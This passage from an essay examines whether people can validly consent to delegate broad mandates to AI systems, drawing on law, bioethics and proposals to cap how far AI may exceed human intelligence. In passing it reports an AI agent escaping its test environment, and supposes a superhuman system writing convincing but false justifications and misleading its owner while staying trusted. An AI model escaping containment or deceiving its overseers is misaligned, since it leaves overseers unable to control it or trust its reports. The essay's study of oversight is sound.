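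The owner could use the same protection if the seller's form let the system share her customer list with competitors. But her main risk comes from what she bargained for, a system that can sell parts of her firm, and courts seldom rewrite the central bargain of a contract. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms exempts the main subject of a contract from review if its wording is plain, and it protects only consumers.

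Legislatures face a problem more like hers when they give power to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how American law handles this. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a "major question". The agency must notify the public, consider the public's comments and give its true reasons for the decision. Courts can check those reasons even when they cannot judge whether the decision was right.

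A 1983 Supreme Court case shows how that check works. A road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The justices ruled against the agency because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. They did not have to know how many lives either device would save to reach that decision.

Caputo suggests that an AI system could similarly propose the threshold at which a company must fully evaluate a model's risks, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal. The analysis is preliminary and concerns decisions about governing AI, but the rules would also suit a private mandate. For example, the instruction "Maximize my retirement fund without closing the plant" is an intelligible principle, and selling a division is a major question.

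The check on reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI. The justices caught the agency because it had left something out, but a superhuman system could write a thorough justification for almost any decision, and the reviewer might not be able to tell a simplified answer from a false one. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning will reveal more about its real reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. If they do, review could work better for AI than it does for agencies, but the owner can't count on that yet.

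### Consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill explain why consent might be valid without much foresight. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they argue that a person who consents waives particular norms that would otherwise protect her. Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, but a patient who agrees to an operation waives the norm against it for that surgeon and that purpose. All other norms stay in force, so the surgeon still may not lie to her or remove a kidney to sell.

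Manson and O'Neill think a demand for full information makes no sense, because anyone can always add detail to a description. A patient has to understand what she is waiving, and her surgeon has to tell her honestly and clearly what matters to that decision. She should also be able to ask for more information and change her mind.

By this standard, the owner can consent to a lot. She can let the system choose her suppliers without knowing which ones it will pick, because she normally has the right to choose them herself and she understands what it means to let the system do it.

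The account also limits what her consent covers. An instruction to do "whatever is best" does not specify any norm, so it is doubtful that she has waived one. Manson and O'Neill also point out that people consent to an act under a description, not to everything the act causes. If the system's choice of suppliers forces the plant to close, the owner authorized the choice but did not thereby consent to the closure, and someone still has to answer for it. She also can waive only the norms that protect her, not those that protect the plant's workers.

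### Costs that fall on other people

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that a user's consent to share her data with a digital platform is morally doubtful. The platform can use her data to infer things about people who never agreed to share theirs, and people "lack authority to sign others up to suffer the costs of our consent".

Applied without limits, this principle would forbid much of ordinary life. A new bakery takes customers from an old one, and nobody thinks it needs the old one's permission. Most of the effects the owner's system has on other people are similar. Employment, contract and competition law already determine which losses a firm may impose on others, and the system should have to obey those laws as the owner does.

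The research director's successor system is different because it could kill people or end up controlling them, and no body of law permits a private company to do either. Lazar argues that anyone who governs others needs a good purpose, proper procedures and the right to rule, which comes from democratic authorization. Competence is not enough, since citizens would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator.

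Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of failing this kind of test because they deploy extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while professing respect for democracy. Yet in 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, one of the accused companies, wrote that the limits and goals of superintelligent systems should be decided democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also makes public support a condition, and *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

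Voters in a referendum could not foresee the successor's behavior any better than the director can. Lazar compares authorization to consent and thinks both are doubtful when people do not know what they are agreeing to, so a vote does not remove the problem of ignorance. But a vote does change what people have to know. On this account, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have the right to decide and are following the rules, but she does not need a technical explanation of the AI model.

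Suppose a town secretly appoints a hundred litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a resident to pick up trash, she cannot tell whether he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. A public register would fix this, and the town would not need to predict what the constables will order.

A vote in one country would still leave out everyone abroad, and the successor might harm them just as much. Governments do expose foreigners to some risks, such as by building nuclear power plants near a border. But treaties and liability rules cover some of those risks, and the possible damage is limited, while the director cannot offer such a limit for the successor.

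### The owner's mandate, rewritten

A lawyer who borrowed from biobanks, contract law and administrative law might rewrite the owner's five-year contract as follows:

1. The mandate lasts three months and then lapses unless the owner signs again.
2. It states a goal for those months and a budget. Within the budget, the system may buy, set prices and hire.
3. The system needs her signature, after ten days' notice, to sell a division, borrow more than $50,000 or dismiss more than three people.
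4. At the start of each term, the system writes down the sales, cash and staff numbers it expects, and what would show that its plan is failing. An accountant who gets the figures directly from the bank compares them with the results.
5. One division keeps a human manager who works without the system, and the whole firm does so for two weeks a year.
6. The mandate ends at once if the firm's value falls 20 percent below what it was when she first signed.

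Each signature now covers far fewer decisions. If she can predict each major decision with 90 percent accuracy, she has about a 1.5 percent chance of foreseeing all forty in five years, but an 81 percent chance of foreseeing the two in an average quarter.

The sixth term is there because small losses accumulate. If the contract only limited the firm's losses to 5 percent of its value each quarter, twenty bad quarters could leave her with 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, of what she started with, without the firm ever breaking the rule.

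These protections can reduce the owner's profits. A superhuman manager's best plan might lose money for two years before it pays off, and a quarterly review would probably end it. If she renews only after good quarters, the system may favor plans that look good within three months. Conitzer's ants lost their colonies by allowing only what they could recognize, and the owner could lose profits in the same way. She may reasonably accept that loss to avoid losing the firm.

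### Knowing when to stop

A right to revoke protects the owner only if she can tell when to use it. To know that the system is quietly ruining her firm, she might need the same understanding of its plans that she lacked when she signed. If so, short terms would not solve the problem, because she would lack that understanding at every renewal too.

This objection is too strong, because recognizing a bad result is often easier than predicting one. The owner can see that cash is half what the system forecast, even if she doesn't know why. She doesn't have to identify the right moment to cancel, since the mandate lapses unless she finds a reason to renew it. Lazar allows that a patient may sensibly choose a treatment nobody can explain if trials show that it works better, she can trust her doctor, and she and her doctor want the same thing. Each quarter gives the owner a little evidence, like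 that from a trial, about whether the system works.

Good results are only limited evidence that the strategy is safe, however. Suppose the system's strategy has a 2 percent chance of bankrupting her in any quarter. She would have an 85 percent chance of getting through the first eight quarters without a disaster (0.98^8), and would probably feel reassured. Over all twenty quarters, her chance of bankruptcy would be about one in three. An accountant who checks results against forecasts would not detect this risk until the bankruptcy happened. Someone would have to examine the strategy itself, which requires some of the understanding she lacks.

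Some harms also never show up as missed forecasts. Claude users rated conversations in which they had adopted a false belief more favorably than average. An owner who relies on the system for her view of the market could likewise be misled and still be happy to renew its mandate.

Lazar holds that consent is morally effective only if a person has a reasonable alternative. If the owner can no longer run the firm without the system by the fourth year, her sixteenth signature therefore carries less authority than her first, even if she knows far more about the system by then. The division with a human manager is meant to preserve that alternative, but it will look wasteful in every quarter when the system does better, and she will be tempted to drop it. If many owners do the same under competitive pressure, their renewals together amount to gradual disempowerment.

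Revocation also does not undo what has already happened. UK Biobank can stop new research on a donor's samples but cannot recall finished studies. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a harder case, in which developers train AI models on people's personal data. Once the data have shaped a model, removing their influence is very difficult without retraining the model, so people cannot withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

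The director could also break his mandate into stages, letting the system propose a design, then train a small version, then test it, with people outside the laboratory approving each step. That works as long as the successor stays on machines he controls, because revoking the mandate won't stop a system that can copy itself elsewhere.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes to limit the intelligence gap between AI and people directly. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass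 each threshold.

Their reason is close to Conitzer's. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal ties the first threshold to people's continued ability to monitor models. It includes no figure for the limit, no way to check that laboratories comply and no penalty for those that don't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI reports that it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. But the company chose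 this pause for itself, so it was not a limit shared with other laboratories.

As a yardstick, OpenAI favors *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that developers could therefore use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

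Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity, which reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's worries. A limit on the first stage would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and developers could use the delay to invent better training methods.

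There is good evidence that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that publicly downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the first stage of training could miss gains from models that reason for longer.

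Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would be very bad at predicting text that contained a Z, so its high perplexity would make it seem less capable than it was. They still think a limit would do some good alongside other measures.

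### What a limit would do for appreciation

Whether a principal can appreciate a mandate depends on its breadth, duration and reversibility as much as on the system's ability, so even a perfect measure of capability would not settle the question. Peng could appreciate his mandate to superhuman agents, while an owner who gives a much weaker system five years and the power to sell her firm may have no idea what situation it will leave her in. If the law limits only how capable models can be, whoever writes the contract still decides the mandate's breadth, duration and reversibility.

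A limit could still keep people out of the position of Conitzer's ants. If systems never move far beyond human concepts, an owner can list most of what might happen to her, her accountant can follow a strategy well enough to see a hidden risk, and a court can tell a good reason from a bad one. Short terms and outside review depend on people being able to do these things. A threshold based on whether people can still monitor a model is therefore more useful here than one based on perplexity, although monitoring shows what a system is doing, not what will happen to people as a result.

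Under a limit, the director could not authorize the successor until someone had demonstrated adequate safeguards. That would reduce the danger to his neighbors, but it would not by itself give anyone the right to accept the remaining danger on their behalf. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They do not say how society should decide. If the laboratories agreed on a number among themselves, the neighbors would have no more say in it than they had in the director's original decision.
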